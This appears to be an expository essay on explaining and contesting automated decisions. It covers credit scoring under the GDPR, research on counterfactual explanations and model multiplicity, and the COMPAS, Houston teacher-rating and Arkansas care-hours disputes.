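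She also needs to know the threshold, which the phone company sets. A score of 530 may be enough for one company and too low for another. An agency can fully explain its score without telling an applicant why a company turned her down, or whether the score was the reason.

The credit card entry is correct. Kern has never had a card, so the table gives her 30 points, while someone who has held one for 15 years gets 200. She may think it absurd to lose 170 points for never having borrowed on a card, but neither the table nor her file could show whether the difference is justified. To find out, she would need the payment records of many other people.

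Even those can mislead. The agency might have records for 20,000 customers, half of them with a credit card, and count how many later missed a payment.

| Customers | Without a card | Missed a payment | With a card | Missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 2,000 | 80 (4%) |
| 30 and over | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 340 (3.4%) | 10,000 | 160 (1.6%) |

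Within each age group, having a card makes no difference to how often people miss payments. In the bottom row, people without a card are more than twice as likely to miss a payment because younger customers miss more payments and also have fewer cards. The card criterion is therefore a proxy for age. Kern, at 35, is as reliable as cardholders in her age group, but she loses points because most people without cards are younger than she is.

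An auditor with the full records could discover this, but Kern could not. Even if the auditor had found that cards predicted payment in every age group, that would not settle whether a company should be allowed to penalise people for not borrowing.

### Complaints about the new score

Consumers raised both kinds of objection after SCHUFA's change. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on cases that consumers brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers recorded these cases because they were striking, so the report can show what went wrong for some people but not how often.

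One consumer had almost exactly Kern's problem. The file gave the wrong length of residence at an address, and SCHUFA would correct it only if the consumer supplied an official certificate of residence at their own expense. It did not say where the wrong date had come from. Another consumer wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had received no reply by early May. A third asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct. A calculation that anyone can repeat helps people find errors, but SCHUFA must still respond when they report them.

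Several people could not understand why their rating had fallen when their finances had not changed. One person's rating rose under the old system and dropped sharply under the new one a day later. Another, with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, received 695 points. Such a person can use the new calculation to see how the 695 points came about, but not why the rating fell, because the earlier rating came from a different rule, whose results consumers could not recalculate. People who asked SCHUFA about their own case sometimes got only general remarks about the procedure.

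In other complaints, consumers accepted the calculation but disputed the criteria. They objected to losing points for moving house, for switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider, and for enquiries by companies whose bills they had paid on time. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A 22-year-old thought it unfair to treat the short history that comes with being young as a sign of risk.

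None of these complaints shows that a criterion is wrong. People who have recently moved may miss more payments on average, even if the person complaining never has. SCHUFA's records could be used to check this, but one consumer's experience cannot settle it. Publishing the criteria let consumers plan for a better score, but it also led some to feel that they had to keep a more expensive contract because changing providers could hurt their scores.

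Section 37a, a new provision of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, was due to apply from November 2026. vzbv describes it as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany, with more specific requirements on transparency and on which data agencies may use. People will still enforce their individual rights through the GDPR. vzbv considers some questions unresolved, including how consumers can learn what part a score played in a refusal and who ensures that the data and models are sound.

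### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The new version would instead state when organisations may make such decisions. It would also settle a dispute over the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A customer can currently argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" because an employee could have considered the application. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

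The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate, was more cautious on the first point. Its *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition, with limited exceptions, and the emphasis on individual rights. The compromise also accepts the Commission's reading of "necessary". The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. Kern's phone company could more easily defend a fully automated refusal under these drafts, but Kern could still demand human intervention and contest the result.

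The package could also affect how people obtain an explanation. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That wording might worry an applicant like CK, who wants her data explained because she wants a phone contract. The Council's June draft instead refers to an abusive intention, and gives examples such as making a request to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation.

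The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. Only then can Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiate a final text. Article 22 remains in force unchanged in the meantime.

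## What an explanation tells a person who wants a decision reversed

The Court of Justice suggested that an agency might satisfy the GDPR by telling people how far different data would have changed their result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. An example is "we would have approved your loan if your income were €5,000 higher". Such an explanation is easy to understand, and a bank can produce it without revealing how its model works. Two papers from 2026 conclude that counterfactual explanations are rarely enough on their own for someone who thinks the bank got the decision wrong: *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Alice Huang and Thomas Grote.

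### Recourse and contestation

Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. Unlike contestation, it presumes that the refusal was correct. For example, earning €5,000 more would get an applicant the loan and, if the model is sound, also make her better able to repay it. Someone who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid the loan without any such change.

These aims call for different information. Huang and Grote point out that advice for next time must concern things people can alter, such as their savings or work experience. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is useless as advice but valuable in a complaint about age discrimination. If the bank chooses the explanation, it has a reason to choose advice, because it has little to lose by telling applicants how to become better customers but could lose money and trust by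 giving them evidence of an error.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Suppose Ines Varga, an invented applicant, asks for €8,000. The bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent, and its model puts hers at 76 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues would distinguish three decisions about her:

- The normatively correct decision follows the true outcome. If y is 1 when Varga would repay and 0 when she would not, the correct decision is d* = y.
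- The epistemically correct decision follows the true probability of repayment given her features, written p(x). The bank should approve her if p(x) > τ, where τ is its threshold of 0.80.
- The actual decision follows the model's estimate, p̂, applied to the recorded features, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The bank approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

The bank knows only its own estimate of 0.76. If 84 of every 100 people with Varga's true features repay, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If only 76 do, it is epistemically correct, even though 76 of every 100 such people the bank refuses would have repaid. Any lender working with probabilities accepts some mistakes like these.

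"Normatively" here refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay. Freiesleben and colleagues leave that aim and the threshold out of the dispute because they expect most disagreements to end in negotiation, where applicants can hold a bank to its own standards. Someone who thinks the threshold is too high, or that a feature is discriminatory, needs other arguments.

The framework has four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

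| Level | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether Varga would repay | Evidence that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her features warrant | Incorrect data, or disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor, plus a sound intuition |
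| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar | LIME, plus a sound intuition |

### Why an odd explanation does not prove an error

Supporters of post-hoc explanations hope that people will compare the explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 German credit records. They trained a deep decision tree, which is a long series of yes-or-no questions, and searched for the refusal that the smallest change would reverse. The model had turned down someone who asked for 1,344 and would have approved that person for 1,382.

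Requests this similar should get the same answer, and asking for more should not help, so the model is wrong about one of the two. The example doesn't show which one, and the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. The example is also extreme. The tree was right 68 per cent of the time, and approving everyone would have done better, since 70 per cent of the people in the records were good credit risks.

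A correct refusal can come with a strange counterfactual, as in this simplified version of one of the paper's counterexamples. A single feature runs from 0 to 1 and equals a person's true chance of repaying. The bank wants to lend to anyone with a chance of at least 0.5, but its faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. The bank refuses an applicant at 0.20 and tells her that it would have approved her at 0.26. She has found a fault in the model, since a person at 0.26 should also be refused, but her own refusal was correct.

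LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's estimates for nearby cases, gives weaker evidence. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, the formula gave the size of the loan a positive weight, which implies that asking for more makes approval more likely. If common sense is right that asking for more shouldn't help, and the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's nearby estimates must be wrong, but the errors may be too small to change any decision. For example, an estimate of 0.60 where the truth is 0.50 still leads to a correct refusal at a bank with a threshold of 0.80.

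A third method, Anchors, looks for a short rule such that the model almost always makes the same decision in similar cases that meet it, whatever their other features. In a simpler decision tree trained on the same records, certain categories of checking account combined with a loan of more than 31 months always led to refusal. An applicant might object that good savings are reason enough to approve a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a sound objection shows only that the model errs in some similar case, which may not be the applicant's, but their counterexample concerns someone who does not meet the conditions in the objection. If a refused applicant does meet conditions that truly suffice for approval, her own refusal was wrong, and she does not need an Anchor to show it. It is hard to prove that the conditions suffice, however, because other facts can outweigh them,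 as large debts can outweigh a high salary.

Common sense can also be wrong in the other cases. A bank may lawfully treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and a very high income may come from irregular work.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: incorrect data, relevant facts the model left out, and disagreement between equally good models.

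The simplest case is incorrect data. Varga's file lists monthly debt payments of €900, but she has paid off her car and now pays €600. With the right figure, the model's estimate rises from 0.76 to 0.83, so the bank should have approved her by its own standards. The bank could object only by doubting its model, which would also undermine the refusal. If the estimate had risen only to 0.78, the file would still have been wrong, but the refusal would stand. Varga therefore needs to see her data and learn what the model returns for the corrected entry. The paper calls this second entitlement what-if access.

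Now suppose the file is accurate, but Varga has just signed a permanent employment contract and the bank's form has no field for it. Of every 100 people with her recorded features, 76 repay. Of every 100 who also have such a contract, 90 do. The refusal was correct given the recorded features, but not once the contract is considered. Freiesleben and colleagues call the contract overruling evidence, and appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

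They also offer a proof that ideal models make no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when they take more features into account. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50, but the claim can fail at Varga's bank. Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 30 default. New information then splits them into 100 people with a 95 per cent chance and 100 with a 75 per cent chance. The bank now approves only the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second, of whom 75 would have repaid. Its wrong decisions rise from 30 to 80.

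The extra information still benefits the bank. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense for a lender that considers a default four times as costly as losing a good customer. On that scale, the cost of its mistakes falls from 120 to 95. So more information can improve a bank's lending while leading it to refuse more people who would have repaid.

The bank probably has no model that includes employment contracts, so nobody can give Varga the 90 per cent figure. She has to persuade an employee that the contract matters enough. She will also submit only the facts that help her, although Carnap's principle applies equally to those that don't.

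### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves choices that the data do not settle, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if a bank has no reason to prefer one of these models, a person whose predictions differ between them has grounds to contest the decision.

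Suppose Varga's bank trains 200 such models. The table shows two ways in which they might split.

| | 80 approve, 120 refuse | 120 approve, 80 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Models in error if approval is correct | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Models in error if refusal is correct | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| Smallest possible share in error | 40% | 40% |

Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 per cent of the models are wrong about Varga, so a model drawn at random from this group has at least a 40 per cent chance of deciding her case wrongly. This result from the paper does not mean that the decision to refuse her has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, because if people with her features fall below the threshold, every model that refuses her is right. The figure is also the same in both columns, although she would have a much better argument if most of the models approved her.

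The paper does not specify how much disagreement among models should reverse a decision. A single dissenting model would be far too little. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, examined models that predict reoffending from American records. With 500 models, at least one contradicted the others for about 48 per cent of people. With over two million models, the share was 52 per cent. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose reporting a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models in the minority, from 0 to 0.5. They want humans to examine cases with high ratios and do not suggest reversing those decisions automatically.

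The ratio also depends on who builds the models. In an experiment with artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues made the correct answer a coin toss for half of the cases. Ten thousand models trained on identical data missed much of this uncertainty, while 200 models trained on varied samples of the data captured most of it. A bank that wanted few complaints could train all its models on the same records and report that they nearly always agree. It could also dispute which models count as equally good. In the experiment, models counted if they were no more than ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was right about 78 per cent of the time.

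An applicant free to choose the model could keep training new ones until one approved her. To prevent this, Freiesleben and colleagues want a random sample of plausible, accurate models, drawn without regard to the applicant's features. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a randomly drawn model may still discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory model of similar accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research finding that disagreement between models is greatest near the decision threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

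Agreement among the models does not show that a refusal was right. If Varga's file contains the wrong debt payments, all 200 models will use the wrong figure. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, warn that models can agree and still be wrong. They use inconsistent predictions to decide which cases to send to a human expert, and weigh missed errors against unnecessary reviews. In their tests, combining several models missed far fewer errors than using one, but moderately increased the number of reviews. Their analysis assumes that the expert decides each case correctly.

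So disagreement is a good reason to review Varga's refusal, but a corrected entry that lifts her estimate above the threshold is a much stronger reason to reverse it.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn it from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review. They require only the second kind for contestability. The person who asked for 1,344 would probably meet this standard, even without proof that the refusal was wrong.

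Many people would not receive a counterfactual that reveals so much. Huang and Grote discuss three ways in which a decision can go wrong:

- A model may discriminate. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was the subject of a lawsuit over personality tests that employers used for low-skill service jobs. He needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. "You would have got one with more work experience" might also be true, but would not have helped his case.
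- A generally accurate model may not fit a particular person. In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet helps only if he knows enough medicine to see why it does not apply.
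- The data or a calculation may be wrong. A bank rejects Aisha, another invented applicant, because of an error in her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing Aisha her record would be simpler and more reliable.

Usually, many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, so an organisation can choose the one that suits it. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this. Sending the person every relevant counterfactual is hardly practical. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test changes to combinations of features as well as to each feature alone. With one alternative value for each, three features require 7 tests and ten require 1,023.

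Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose the questions themselves and query the model a limited number of times. A summary of how the model works would help them decide what to ask, and so would a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. Behm might not have suspected the personality test, but a case worker who knew his medical history could have suggested asking about it.

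*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a similar scheme in more detail. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she submits a query with her graduation year changed from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference on appeal, but the higher score would not automatically reverse the rejection.

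### Gaming, cost and the burden on applicants

Queries could teach people how to manipulate a model. Huang and Grote acknowledge this and add that already privileged people are best placed to take advantage of it. Enough queries could also let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data, so both proposals limit the number of queries. Limits work less well when people pool their queries, since a thousand rejected applicants with 50 each have 50,000 between them. Stewart wants people to share their results because shared results can reveal discrimination that one person would miss, but sharing would also make the model easier to copy.

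A lender could cheat too, by recognising test queries and answering them with a fairer model than the one it uses for real applications. Stewart compares this to fraud in vehicle emissions tests and proposes unannounced inspections, mandatory logs and penalties. An applicant's right to test the model would then depend on an outside auditor who checks that the test is genuine.

Stewart estimates that a testing system would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a model. The estimate draws on figures such as those from the American system for disputing credit records, in which about 4 per cent of consumers file a dispute each year, at a cost of $5 to $10 per dispute. It leaves out the trained helpers Stewart thinks many people would need. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training several models and reading every applicant's extra evidence would be expensive, but argue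 that an organisation that cannot afford to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

Applicants may bear the heaviest burden. They must suspect an error, think of the right question and understand the answer, often soon after losing a job or a home. *Conceptualising Contestability* lists cost, time and ignorance of one's rights as reasons people do not take automated decisions to court. A query tool removes only some of these obstacles. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests that run on request and produce a report in plain language. These would work better for common suspicions, such as age or sex discrimination, than for a case like Yaojun's.

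Case workers could help with unusual cases, but one employed by the bank would have divided loyalties, and Huang and Grote do not settle how much expense is tolerable. Their remedy for Aisha would require much less of her. The bank would show her the data it holds, ask her to confirm them, and rerun the application if anything was wrong.

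## Secret scores in American courts: sentencing, teacher ratings and care hours

Aisha's bank could correct her record and run the model again. In three American disputes, people who doubted a score could not have it checked this way. A Wisconsin defendant could read the answers behind his risk score but not the formula that combined them. Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs over ratings that neither they nor the school district could recalculate. Disabled people in Arkansas lost hours of home care after a state agency replaced nurses' judgement with a formula it had barely announced.

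### The risk score in Eric Loomis's sentence

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), derives the scores from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Judges see three scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The scores describe groups of similar people, so a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of breaking supervision rules can score high for violence without ever having been violent.

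The best-known legal challenge to the program is the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a background report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

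Loomis argued on appeal that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its weighting of the factors secret. The court replied that the assessment listed 21 questions and answers, including a count of 12 earlier arrests, and that he could have checked and disputed any of them or offered other evidence that the score was wrong.

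That would catch a mistake like the one in Aisha's file, but not a mistake in the formula. Loomis also objected to COMPAS's use of sex, though he and the state disagreed about how the program used it. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not decide who was right. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

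### Permission with warnings

The court let judges consider COMPAS scores, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning that makes five points:

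- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

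Loomis's judge had not seen this full warning. The sentence stood largely because the judge said, after Loomis challenged it, that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim, and at sentencing he had named the risk assessment among his reasons. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an algorithm informs a human decision, oversight must cover both how the algorithm reached its result and how that result affected the decision. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have shown how much the score influenced this judge.

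Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and got few answers, yet they had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. The law professor Danielle Citron noted in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis knew about the score but not where it came from. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the ruling stood. The ruling depends on judges reading a warning and then giving the score the right weight. A later section examines experiments that test this ability.

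### An audit from outside

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica journalists published a test of COMPAS that did not require its formula. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched names and birth dates to court records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and compared the results for black and white defendants.

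| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

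Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and the last row supports the company's position, because a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups.

The percentages in the last row are probably too high. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists' dataset included too many reoffenders, and that the share who reoffended within two years was 36.2 per cent, not 45.1 per cent. The correction hardly changes the error rates that caused the controversy.

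### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

The table contains two standards of fairness. The first, which statisticians call equal calibration, is that a given score should correspond to the same chance of reoffending in every group. The second is that the tool should make each kind of error equally often in every group. If one group reoffends more often than another, no tool that makes mistakes can meet both standards.

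In an invented example, a tool gives 200 people in two groups a high or low score. In both groups, 70 per cent of people with a high score and 20 per cent of people with a low score reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| People with a high score | 60, of whom 42 reoffend | 40, of whom 28 reoffend |
| People with a low score | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 60, of whom 12 reoffend |
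| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 18 of 50 (36%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 8 of 50 (16%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The scores are equally calibrated for both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is nearly twice as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. More people in group A reoffend, so the tool must give high scores to more of that group for a score to mean the same risk in both. Three in ten of those high scores go to people who will not reoffend, and because group A has fewer such people, each of them is more likely to get one.

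Suppose the designers equalise the error rates instead, so that in each group 20 per cent of non-reoffenders get a high score and 20 per cent of reoffenders get a low one. In group A, 40 reoffenders and 10 non-reoffenders get high scores, so a person with a high score has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. In group B, 32 reoffenders and 12 non-reoffenders get high scores, so the chance is 73 per cent.

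The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders with a high score, and f the share of non-reoffenders with a high score. The chance that someone with a high score reoffends is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If t and f are the same in both groups but p is not, the result differs between the groups unless f is zero, meaning the tool never raises a false alarm. A similar formula for low scores also gives different results for the two groups unless the tool misses no reoffenders.

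In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for white defendants as it had for black defendants, 51 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score would have reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of black defendants with such a score. A judge would then have had to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

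ProPublica's audit therefore showed a disparity but did not settle whether it was unfair. A person who will not reoffend can reasonably want the same protection from false alarms as anyone else, while a judge needs a score that means the same thing for everyone. Statistics cannot determine which of these matters more. The rates are also based on arrests, so they reflect any bias in policing, as in Creel's example. Laws that require audits, such as New York City's law on hiring tools, have to specify which disparities to measure.

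### Teacher ratings that nobody could recompute

In Houston, a secret score was the main evidence against some teachers. From 2011 the school district rated teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results. The software company SAS calculated it with a system called EVAAS, which compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the statewide average and divided the difference by its margin of statistical error. A teacher who scored below −2 was "well below" standard. A teacher at −1.99 got a better rating than one at −2.01, although the gap between them was meaningless.

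The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained why a teacher could not check a rating. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access to the code than any teacher had.

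Each teacher's rating also depended on other teachers' data. In a simplified example, three classes improve by 10, 12 and 14 points, which puts the first teacher 2 points below the average of 12. If the 14 was a typing error for 8, the average is 10 and the first teacher is exactly average. That teacher could check every mark in their own class and never find the mistake. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other teachers' reports.

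The US Constitution forbids the state from taking a person's property without a fair procedure, known as due process, and a teacher's contract can count as property. The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court found the dismissals unfair. Smith held that teachers also needed a way to test their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. If secret algorithms prevent due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

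Smith let the due process claim go to trial without deciding it. He dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the argument that value-added scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. He held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were related to teachers' effect on test results. A teacher could therefore have a right to check that SAS had calculated the scores correctly without having a right to a better measure of teaching.

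The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, according to the union statement reprinted by Ravitch (2017) in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had already stopped using EVAAS in 2016. The settlement reportedly ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

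Smith mentioned Loomis's case in a footnote as one in which the score had not decided the outcome. Houston had similarly argued that a hearing officer was free to ignore a teacher's score, but Smith found this hard to believe because the district had official targets for removing teachers with low scores.

### Care hours in Arkansas

The main issue in the Arkansas dispute was how the state had introduced its formula. Until January 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing to give elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Department of Human Services then began sorting people into "resource utilization groups" based on an assessment, and the group determined the hours. The programme served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge*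 (2018).

The department cut care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, among others. The two sued in federal court, and Judge Marshall ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of how its method had changed, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In January 2017, seven recipients sued in state court, saying the switch had reduced their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The court temporarily stopped the department from cutting their care, and the state's supreme court upheld that order.

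The litigation also exposed mistakes in the software. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Someone with Ledgerwood's condition could have confirmed every answer on the assessment and still received the wrong result. Finding this kind of fault requires access to the code, or at least to a written rule that an expert can compare with the results.

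The state court's main ruling, in May 2018, rested on the department's public notice rather than on those mistakes. Judge Wendell Griffen found that the notice had failed to describe the nature and significance of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. He barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had properly adopted a rule. The department then adopted an emergency rule and kept using the method. Griffen held it in contempt, Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. In April 2019 the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule met the terms of Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

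Arkansas could not return to the nurses' judgement either, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. By 2019 the state was using a different algorithm, and people were suing over that one too. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* reports that in one case the department ended a woman's care on the day it received her appeal. The plaintiffs argued that federal rules required the state to continue benefits until it had decided the appeal.

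### A prediction rule with three conditions

Northpointe and SAS could keep their formulas secret partly because their customers assumed that good predictions required complicated ones. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption on ProPublica's data in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, produces a rule list, a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies.

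CORELS starts with a stock of possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". In the COMPAS experiment it had about 122, enough for nearly 1.8 million different ordered lists of three. It gives each list a cost, which it tries to make as small as possible:

cost = share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules.

The second term keeps the list short. With about 6,200 people in the training data, an extra rule must prevent more than 31 mistakes to be worth including. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that this also discourages rules that only fit chance patterns in the data.

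CORELS can rule out many lists at once without checking each one. It gives every list a penalty equal to its error rate plus 0.005 for each rule. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong about 33 per cent of people, for a penalty of 0.345. Another list begins with two rules that misjudge 34 per cent of all the people, so its penalty is at least 0.35. Adding rules cannot correct those mistakes, because each person's prediction comes from the first rule that fits, so CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has examined or eliminated every possible list, it has proved that no other list built from those conditions has a lower penalty on the training data.

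Angelino and colleagues repeated the process ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data for testing. This list is typical of seven of the ten runs:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict that they will reoffend.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict that they will reoffend.
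4. Otherwise, predict that they will not.

On the data held back for testing, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, against 66.0 per cent for COMPAS, a difference too small to matter. An even simpler list, which used only age and prior offences, did about as well.

Suppose a 19-year-old defendant named Noah Reed has no record. He can see that the first rule applies to him, and that a woman of his age with no record would get the opposite prediction. Loomis and the state of Wisconsin never managed to establish what COMPAS did with a defendant's sex, but Reed could ask a judge directly whether a court should count being a young man against him. The answer is not in the list, and Angelino and colleagues do not recommend using the list in court.

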